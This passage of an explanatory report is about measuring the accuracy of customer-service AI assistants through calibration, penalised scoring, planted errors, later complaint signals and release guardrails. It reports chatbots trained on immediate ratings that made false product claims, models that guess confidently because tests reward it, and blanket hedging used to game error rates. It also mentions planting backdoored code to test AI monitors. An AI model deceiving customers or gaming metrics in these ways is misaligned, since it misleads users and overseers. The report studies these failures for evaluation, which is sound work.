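The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gaps, regardless of direction, with each gap weighted by its share of answers. Here it is 0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.10 × 15 = 6 points. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an error of about 32 points for a model that answers from retrieved documents and gave many wrong answers with confidence above 80%.

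The six-point average doesn't show that 21 of the 36 errors are in the 98% row. It also doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If version B attached 91% to every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the number to find mistakes. By the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, a right answer in this table has higher confidence than a wrong one 59% of the time (counting ties as half), which is not much better than guessing.

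*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, gives two more extreme cases. A model that always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error if its answers are all wrong, and the worst possible one if they are all right. Calibration error is therefore a poor substitute for counting confident errors.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

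*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors partly to the way developers test their models. The first stage of training leaves a model unreliable on arbitrary facts that it has seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that it will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores 0.

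Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful but honest reply might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so adding one more test for made-up facts won't help much if all the others still reward guessing.

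The *Nature* paper, a later version of the same argument, shows the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a required confidence t in each question and score the answers accordingly: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

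p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

Suppose one assistant answers 100 questions and gets 88 right and 12 wrong. Another gets 82 right and 3 wrong, and declines to answer the other 15.

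| Required confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Assistant that always answers | Assistant that declines 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 88 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76 | 79 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 52 | 73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −20 | 55 |

The first assistant answered 15 more questions than the cautious one, getting 6 right and 9 wrong. Because it was right on 40% of the extra questions, it scores higher only when t is below 0.4.

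A company can set t from its own costs. If a right answer saves the shoe shop $4 compared with passing the question to staff, and a wrong one costs $12 more than passing it on, the penalty should be 12/4 = 3, so t = 0.75. For advice on using a waterproofing spray indoors, a wrong answer might cost a hundred times what a right one saves, and t would be about 0.99.

The *Nature* paper also tested whether this scoring would change a developer's decisions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each SimpleQA question twice, and the same model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined. For GPT-5 this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer watching accuracy alone would have rejected the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule,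 the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

### Objections to the penalty

Customers don't say how sure they want the assistant to be, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't. Companies can write the confidence threshold into the assistant's standing instructions, but they would still need to audit real answers to see whether this works.

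A single fixed penalty also imposes the same attitude to risk on everyone. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this objection to training methods that use a fixed penalty, and adds that an earlier attempt to train a model on varying confidence targets did not produce distinct behaviour at each target. The four models in the *Nature* experiment declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the agreement check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

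Right, wrong and declined are also crude categories. The penalised score deducts as much for a wrong closing time as for dangerous safety advice, and as much for "I think it's 30 days" as for "You have 30 days" when both are wrong. It therefore complements the confident-error rate but can't replace it. It is also sensitive to grading mistakes, because marking a right answer as wrong lowers the score by four points at t = 0.75. If a grader did this to one right answer in 20, the score of the assistant that always answers would drop from 52 to about 34.

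Penalties for wrong answers help only when a model can detect, or learn to detect, that its answer may be wrong. A customer service assistant that reads an outdated returns page may have no indication that the 30-day limit is out of date, however large the penalty. Asking twice wouldn't help either, since both answers would come from the same page.

### What stated confidence tracks

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason for caution about asking a model how sure it is and sending its low-confidence answers to staff, which many companies would like to do instead of labelling. Eight models answered test questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model was shown its own answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The models stated their confidence before being told about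 this choice.

Kumaran measured how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and answers the model kept from those it withdrew. Guessing would score 50% on both. Confidence predicted whether the model kept an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 16 percentage points on average. In the four models that didn't reason step by step first, confidence scored 51% to 68% on correctness. The models' internal probabilities, after adjustment, scored 62% to 80%.

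The gap alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withdraws any answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts the truth. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from the internal probabilities. In the same four models, what remained still predicted the decision (a median of 64%) but not correctness (49%). This suggests that stated confidence includes a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether it is right. The evidence is weaker for the four reasoning models, because the probability of a single word captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. For them, stated confidence was sometimes the better guide to correctness.

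Results also vary by model and task. On competition mathematics, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that accuracy rose with stated confidence in GPT-5 and o4-mini but hardly changed with it in other leading models. Training with a suitable reward brought confidence more in line with accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a teenager's work. In five of them, confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence cut-off that suits one version of an assistant may be useless for the next.

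Suppose the company sends the least confident fifth of version B's answers to staff, and stated confidence scores 65% on correctness. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the clerk, those 20,000 answers contain about 36% of the errors. The other 80,000 go out with about 5,750 errors, an error rate of 7.2% instead of 9%. With a signal that scored 80%, the rate would be 4.7%. The filter is worth having if staff have time for the extra cases and correct them, but passing it is weak evidence that an answer is right. The company should audit the answers that pass, since customers receive them without a check.

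### How current models score when wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, or t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at launch that the best models scored only slightly above zero, about what they would have got by declining every question.

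Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines Artificial Analysis' results from spring 2026, its update that autumn, and the December standings in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last three columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | −54 |
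| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn) | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 43 |

Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score. The October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the improvement. In spring, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but its net score was lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33.

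Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right (12 out of 21). Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. The lowest in December was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. With a penalty of 3, a model with a 4% rate would match Fable 5.2's score by getting only about half of the questions right, assuming neither changed its behaviour. The choice of penalty can therefore determine which model scores highest.

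Models take this test without searching the web or consulting documents, and its questions are meant to be hard. A shop's AI assistant that has been given the right policy should make far fewer errors, so the 12% figure doesn't predict its error rate.

### Counting useful answers as well

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate in December, at 8%. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in the autumn results, at 1%. Models of that size know relatively little, but they can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question they don't know the answer to. An assistant can lower its confident-error rate in the same way, or by adding "but please check our terms" to every reply.

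The company should therefore report the rate alongside the useful-answer rate, the share of all answers that are accurate, complete and plain enough to act on without checking. In this invented example, three assistants give the same 100 answers and differ only in where they express doubt.

| | Never hedges | Hedges when unsure | Hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 91 | 82 | 0 |
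| Right but hedged | 0 | 9 | 91 |
| Wrong and plain | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong but hedged | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| **Confident-error rate** | **9%** | **3%** | **0%** |
| **Useful-answer rate** | **91%** | **82%** | **0%** |

All three assistants have an error rate of 9%. The second assistant's warnings are informative because 6 of its 15 hedged answers are wrong, compared with 3 of its 85 plain ones. A customer who checks every hedged answer finds an error about every two or three checks. With the third assistant, she would need about 11 checks per error, and most people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Hedged right answers still have some value, so it makes sense to report them separately instead of counting them as failures.

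Some tests already combine measures in this way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Its version of a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, is stricter and gives a task no credit if the work contains one material hallucination. But an abandoned task also scores zero, so a model loses no points by attempting a task when its confidence is low.

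Audits of real answers may also not show whether the assistant declines when it should, because customers may seldom ask questions it can't answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) measures restraint, resistance to making things up and calibration together, using questions about invented things, recent events, obscure facts and material whose supporting text is missing. The shoe shop could ask about a boot it has never sold, or remove the sale terms from the assistant's documents and ask for the return deadline. It should then put the terms back and ask again, to check that the assistant doesn't simply decline every question about the deadline.

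## Measuring reviewers with planted errors and following cases after they close

An audit of sent answers shows how many errors got through, but not whether the reviewers caught many others or the drafts contained few to begin with. A company can find out by planting errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also look for errors that everyone missed by following cases after they close, when customers start to feel the consequences.

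### Planting errors in a queue

The idea of planting errors comes from software testing. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM described it in 1972 as a way to estimate how many faults a program still contained. One tester inserts a known number of faults, and the others try to find as many faults as they can.

At the shoe shop, an auditor starts with drafts that she has checked against the returns policy and found correct. She puts one realistic mistake in each, such as changing 14 days to 30 or deleting the condition that the boots must be unworn. She records the kind of mistake and its severity on the audit's scale, and a colleague confirms that the mistake is material. The draft then enters a clerk's normal queue, looking like any other. The clerk gets credit for a catch only if she corrects the mistake or stops the draft because of it, not if she makes an unrelated edit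 such as rewriting the greeting.

Whatever the clerk decides, the system must withhold the planted draft and send the customer the correct version. This should happen automatically, because people forget. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (McConnell, 1997) lists forgetting to remove the planted faults as a common problem with the method.

Clerks should know that the shop plants errors, but not where. Telling a clerk right after her decision that a draft was a test also gives her the quick feedback reviewers normally lack.

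Other fields where mistakes are dangerous already do this. US clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of their internal AI agents and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun testing the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

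### Fictitious weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used planted threats for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plan to introduce Threat Image Projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item.

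*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million fictitious threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fictitious items also caught more real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

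But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fictitious ones. Buser and colleagues therefore consider the scores useful for comparing screeners or periods, but warn that a screener who scores 90% will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

Scores for individual screeners also need a lot of data. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. It took about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Reaching 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for the person, took 214 on average. They found that a standard formula predicted the effect of test length well. If a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability

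kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 10 images instead of 100, k is 0.1 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.19. If the same figures applied at the shoe shop, giving each of five clerks ten planted errors would say something about the team but almost nothing about who was best. (Clerks may differ more from one another than trained screeners do, which would make the scores more reliable.)

Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether the screeners improved or came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%. A shop should also retire a planted error once a few clerks have seen it, because they will tell the others about it.

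Planted errors can also show when reviewers need a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes.

### Estimating how many real errors passed

Suppose the shop's clerks review 10,000 drafts in a month, including 50 with planted errors. They catch 20 of the 50, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. In the same month they correct 120 real material errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, then

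real errors present = real errors caught / share of planted errors caught = 120 / 0.40 = 300,

and 180 of them passed. The interval on the 40% makes a large difference to the result.

| Share of planted errors caught | Real errors present | Real errors passed |
|---|---|---|
| 53.8% (top of the interval) | about 220 | about 100 |
| 40% | 300 | 180 |
| 27.6% (bottom of the interval) | about 435 | about 315 |

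Someone also has to confirm that the 120 corrections fixed real, material errors. If a third of them were matters of taste, the estimate would fall to 200.

With 200 planted errors and the same 40% catch rate, the range would narrow to about 255 to 360. But 2% of drafts would then contain a planted error, when only about 3% contain a real one. People are better at finding things that turn up often, so the clerks might become more alert. That would be good for customers, and it is one reason airports use the system, but the measured detection rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

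### Whether planted errors are as hard to see as real ones

The calculation assumes that a reviewer is as likely to catch a real error as a planted one. If the clerks catch 40% of planted errors but only 25% of real ones, the 120 corrections imply 480 real errors, of which 360 passed. That is twice the original estimate, and it falls outside the estimate's range because the range accounts only for chance.

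Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones in most cases, as they were at the airport. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers for scientific papers. Its developer planted 100 errors and had to start again because the first set was too easy for the models. To make the errors hard enough, the developer had to delete text from the papers as well as insert mistakes. A shop should do both, since the Canadian tax agency's reviewers mostly overlooked omissions.

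How often a reviewer catches planted errors also depends on the kind of error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model review short financial briefs, some with one planted wrong figure. It caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. Lijo had meant to compare these rates with the rate for errors that weren't planted, but the model that wrote the drafts made none in 140 briefs.

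A single overall rate can therefore mislead if the mix of planted errors differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose 25 of the shop's planted errors are wrong figures and 25 are misapplied rules.

| | Planted | Caught | Real errors caught | Real errors present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 25 | 16 (64%) | 60 | about 94 |
| Misapplied rules | 25 | 4 (16%) | 60 | 375 |
| Total | 50 | 20 (40%) | 120 | about 469 |

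Estimating each kind of error separately gives about 469 errors instead of 300. The figure for rule errors is very uncertain, because catching 4 of 25 planted errors is consistent with a catch rate from about 6% to 35%. The shop would learn most by planting more rule errors.

The most realistic errors to plant are mistakes found in real drafts. The shop could have auditors check a random sample of drafts before the clerks see them, then put the mistakes they find into other drafts. It could also plant invented errors and compare the catch rates. The US aviation regulator planned a similar comparison in 2000. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed testing screeners on both real and fictitious threats.

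Auditing approved drafts can check the estimate from planted errors. If the estimate is that 180 errors passed among roughly 10,000 drafts, auditors who check 400 approved drafts should find about seven. If they find 14, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch.

Planting errors can also help explain why a reviewer missed one, if the system logs what she looked at. In Lijo's experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the rate was 3%, it looked up far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. But whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. These results don't transfer directly to people, but it is still useful to know whether a reviewer checked the source. A clerk who never opened the returns policy may need more time, while one who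 opened it and still approved "30 days" may need training.

### Accepting good drafts and rejecting bad ones

A clerk could catch every planted error by rejecting every draft. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes appropriate reliance as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Measuring it requires tracking both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

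The agreement rate is the share of all advice that people accept. It combines their acceptance of correct advice and their acceptance of wrong advice into one number, so neither can be read from it. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 drafts, of which 30 contain a material error, and each accepts 970. Both have an agreement rate of 97%, even if one rejected all 30 drafts with errors and the other accepted all of those and rejected 30 correct ones.

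| | Clerk 1 | Clerk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| Correct drafts accepted | 964 of 970 (99.4%) | 943 of 970 (97.2%) |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 24 of 30 (80%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Wrong drafts sent | 6 | 27 |

Clerk 2 sends more than four times as many wrong drafts. The agreement rate depends mainly on how clerks treat correct drafts, because most drafts are correct, and the difference between 99.4% and 97.2% looks small.

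Planted errors supply only the second number. For the first, the shop needs drafts it knows are correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers for scientific papers, gives the reviewer one clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms and three copies with errors at three levels of severity. The airport study had no usable figures on false alarms because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. To avoid this problem, the shop should count only changes to the facts as rejections.

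Researchers often use a stricter version that requires people to answer before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) both set out measures of this kind:

reliance on correct advice = switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

self-reliance = kept the right answer / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

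The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues had a self-reliance of 65%. Unlike the simpler measures, these show whether the advice changed someone's mind. They don't fit an ordinary review queue, where the clerk sees the draft first, but a company could use them for the few questions it asks staff to answer before they see the draft.

### Signals that arrive after the survey

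The satisfaction survey is over by the time a customer acts on a wrong answer, but the company's other records may show that something went wrong.

| Later signal | Where to look | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contact on the same subject | Chat, email and telephone logs | A slow delivery, or a new question |
| Correction | Later messages in which staff contradict the first answer | A policy that has changed since |
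| Reversed decision | Refusals that a manager overturns | New evidence from the customer |
| Refund or goodwill credit | Payment records | A faulty product |
| Complaint | Complaints log | Rudeness or a long wait |
| Legal or insurance claim | Legal department | A dispute about something else |

To link a signal to an answer, the company has to store every answer with the customer, the order, the time and the version of the assistant that wrote it. When a refund dispute arrives, someone can look up what the assistant told that customer about that order. An auditor still has to check the answer, because a dispute doesn't prove it was wrong.

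The cheapest improvement may be a box for staff to tick when a customer says, "But you told me something else." On day 26, the boots customer will say that to the clerk who refuses her refund. Without the box, the shop will record only a late return and a correct refusal.

The company should count each signal against the month of the answer, not the month the signal arrived, and compare versions at the same age. Suppose version A led to 20 confirmed errors per 10,000 answers within 120 days, of which only five came to light in the first 30 days. Version B has been live for 30 days and already has nine per 10,000. That is almost twice version A's rate at the same age, although comparing it with version A's 120-day total would make it look less than half as high.

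Many errors never produce a signal. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can't return her boots, she keeps them and never finds out. If it promises too much and the staff honour the promise, the shop loses money and the customer has no reason to complain. Other customers blame themselves for misreading the rules, or decide that a small sum isn't worth an argument. The Canada Revenue Agency received few complaints of any kind compared with the number of calls. Some customers who discover an error simply shop elsewhere. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 590 shoppers in which a loss of trust after wrong advice was associated with weaker intentions to use the assistant again or buy the product. The experiment did not measure actual purchases.

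McConnell says that with software faults, "no news is usually bad news", because few reported faults usually mean too little testing. The same caution applies to a complaints log with few entries.

A company can estimate how many errors its signals miss by auditing old answers. Suppose it checks 400 random answers from six months ago and finds 36 with material errors, only four of which left any trace in later records. Its signals would then catch about 11% of errors, with an interval of roughly 4% to 25%. If the signals reveal 100 errors in a month's answers, the true number is probably between 400 and 2,300.

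### Ratings before and after the consequences

Customers' opinions of the same conversation can change once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people in a simulated online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

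Half of the participants used a model trained on ratings given immediately after a conversation, and the rest used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger AI model had played the customer and supplied the training ratings in both cases. Liang and colleagues scored each decision at −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the participant bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

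| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In an immediate survey, people would have rated the two chatbots about equally good. For the first chatbot, initial ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of people's decisions, partly because it made false claims. A similar model, for example, said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

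The training method works because the chatbot's answer doesn't affect the simulated outcome. Promising 8K resolution can raise a customer's expectations but can't change the television that arrives. Training on immediate ratings rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, while training on later ratings removes most of that reward.

Participants weren't choosing a television for their own homes, and both models were small even by 2025 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants. The experiment also had one of the gaps found in real outcome data. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would never have known if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

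To collect later ratings without simulating anything, a shop could send a random group of customers a second survey after the return deadline, asking what they did and whether the answer turned out to be right. Fewer people will reply than to the first survey, and those who still don't know about an error won't report it. But the boots customer, who gave a 5 on the first day, would now answer differently.

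### How long errors take to surface

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to the page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

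Moffatt bought tickets and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, six days after the chat, so a three-day window for repeat contacts would have missed the application. He and the airline were still exchanging emails on 5 February 2023, when he sent a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, 89 days after the wrong answer, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If the refund staff had been able to look up the chat, they might have found the error in November.

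The tribunal ruled in February 2024, 15 months after the chat, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The error came to light because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a few hundred dollars for over a year, when most customers would probably have given up.

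In a German case, a consumer association caught the error much faster. On 3 April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, falsely said that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The association sent the company a formal warning a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed to stop such claims, but refused to sign the association's undertaking. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court held that Aesthetify would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot only with correct data. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this and the Air Canada ruling as early signs of a trend, but notes that neither came from a top court and that the German court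 allowed an appeal.

The chatbot's answer reassured patients who believed it, so they had little reason to complain. The association took a week to act on the answer of 3 April, but that week doesn't include any earlier period when the chatbot might have been giving similar answers.

Sometimes the person or company an AI answer describes is the first to notice that it is wrong. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes another German case, in which two publishers discovered that Google's AI search summaries were calling them scams. People who searched for the publishers and believed the summary would have stayed away. Google argued that its notice telling users to double-check AI responses protected it from liability, but it lost and plans to appeal.

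Errors that cost the company money can surface sooner, because its own staff have to approve the payment. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that a car dealer's chatbot offered to buy back a customer's BMW, and a sales representative then called him to say the offer was a mistake and withdraw it. The dealer's real offer was $20,000, over $7,000 less than the customer still owed on the car. A company that learns about errors mainly this way will hear about the ones that favour customers but miss many that harm them.

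## Deciding on a release when ratings and accuracy disagree

The company in the worked example has to choose between two versions of its assistant. Version B has the higher satisfaction score (82.8% against 78.2%) and shortens the average case by 1.2 minutes, but its audited error rate is 9%, compared with 5% for version A. The company can weigh these measured error rates against the ratings, whereas OpenAI had only a few testers' doubts to set against good ratings when it launched its GPT-4o update.

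| Measure | What it detects | Delay | Cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and thumbs ratings | Rudeness, confusion, errors customers notice | Minutes | Very low | Survey only happy customers |
| Handle time, containment, adoption | Speed and use | A day | Very low | Rush customers, hide the way to a human |
| Model judge | Sudden changes across all answers | A day | Low, plus an audit to test the judge | Write answers that please the judge |
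| Random audit | Material errors, noticed or not | Weeks | About half an hour of staff time per answer | Choose easy samples, define errors narrowly |
| Confident-error rate | Errors stated without doubt | Weeks | A little more than the audit | Hedge everything |
| Planted errors | Share of errors reviewers catch | Weeks | Staff time to write and withdraw them | Plant obvious errors |
| Refund disputes, corrections, complaints | Errors that cause visible trouble | Weeks to months | Low once records are linked | Make complaining difficult |

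Satisfaction, adoption and handle-time figures arrive before the accuracy audit, so a team that meets a week after a test may have nothing else to look at. The team has to wait for the audit if accuracy is to count in the release decision.

### What an undetected error would have to cost

Version B saves 2,000 staff hours a month, worth $60,000 at an assumed $30 an hour, but adds 5,200 undetected errors. The break-even cost is therefore

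$60,000 / 5,200 = about $11.50 per undetected error.

If these errors cost more than that on average, version B loses money. A wrong closing time may cost less, but a refused refund on a pair of boots costs much more. Version B also produces 1,200 fewer errors that customers notice. If each of those would have taken $5 of staff time to fix, the break-even cost rises to about $12.70.

An average can hide a few very expensive errors. Suppose, ignoring that $5, that the extra errors have these costs:

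| Severity | Extra errors per month | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4,940 | $3 | $14,820 |
| Serious | 255 | $80 | $20,400 |
| Severe | 5 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| **All** | **5,200** | **$11.58 on average** | **$60,220** |

Version B loses slightly more than it saves, and five errors account for over 40% of the loss. An audit of 400 answers has about a 2% chance of including any of the five, so an analyst who relied on it would probably put the cost at about $35,000 and recommend version B.

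A random audit would need about 60,000 answers without a severe error to show that the rate of such errors is below five in 100,000, which isn't practical. It makes more sense to test dangerous questions deliberately before a release, and to send a topic to staff if one wrong answer could do lasting harm.

The company won't pay most of these costs. When the shop refuses the refund, the customer loses the price of the boots. If the company bears a fifth of the $60,220, its own accounts show version B ahead by about $48,000 a month, while customers lose about the same amount. Rulings like the one against Air Canada shift some of the loss back to the company, but few customers go to a tribunal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes a workshop participant who saw too few requirements or incentives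 for AI companies "to worry about harms to human stakeholders". The company should count its customers' losses in full, because they lost the money by relying on what it told them.

### Guardrails and the non-inferiority test

These costs are partly guesswork, so it helps to have a rule that doesn't depend on them every time. A guardrail metric is a measure that may not get worse by more than a set amount, whatever else improves. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the theory behind the release rules at Spotify, the music streaming company. Under such a rule, a new version has to improve at least one success metric and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail metric. (Spotify also looks for any significant deterioration and checks that the experiment ran properly.)

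A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a margin. For errors, the new version passes if

upper confidence limit of (new error rate − old error rate) < margin.

The company has to set the margin before it sees the results, or someone will choose one that the new version happens to meet. A one-point rise in the error rate means 1,000 more wrong answers a month. If the company puts the cost of each at $60, that cancels the $60,000 saving, so one point is the most it should allow. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* (2026) argues that the main benefit of setting a margin is that it makes a team say how much of one thing it would give up for another.

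Many teams use a weaker rule and release the new version unless the test finds that it is significantly worse. Suppose auditors check 100 answers from each version and find five errors in version A's and nine in version B's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from B being 3 points better to 11 points worse. The difference is not statistically significant, but the audit hasn't ruled out a large rise in errors. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against "no difference" but never for it. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that a smaller sample makes a non-significant result more likely without making the two groups any more alike.

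The table shows approximately how often each rule would release version B, given true error rates of 5% and 9%. The non-inferiority test uses a one-point margin and a 5% significance level.

| Answers audited per version | Released if there is no significant difference | Released if it passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | Under 1% |
| 400 | 40% | Under 0.1% |
| 640 | 20% | Under 0.1% |
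| 1,600 | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

Under the weaker rule, a team that wanted to release version B could improve its chances by auditing fewer answers.

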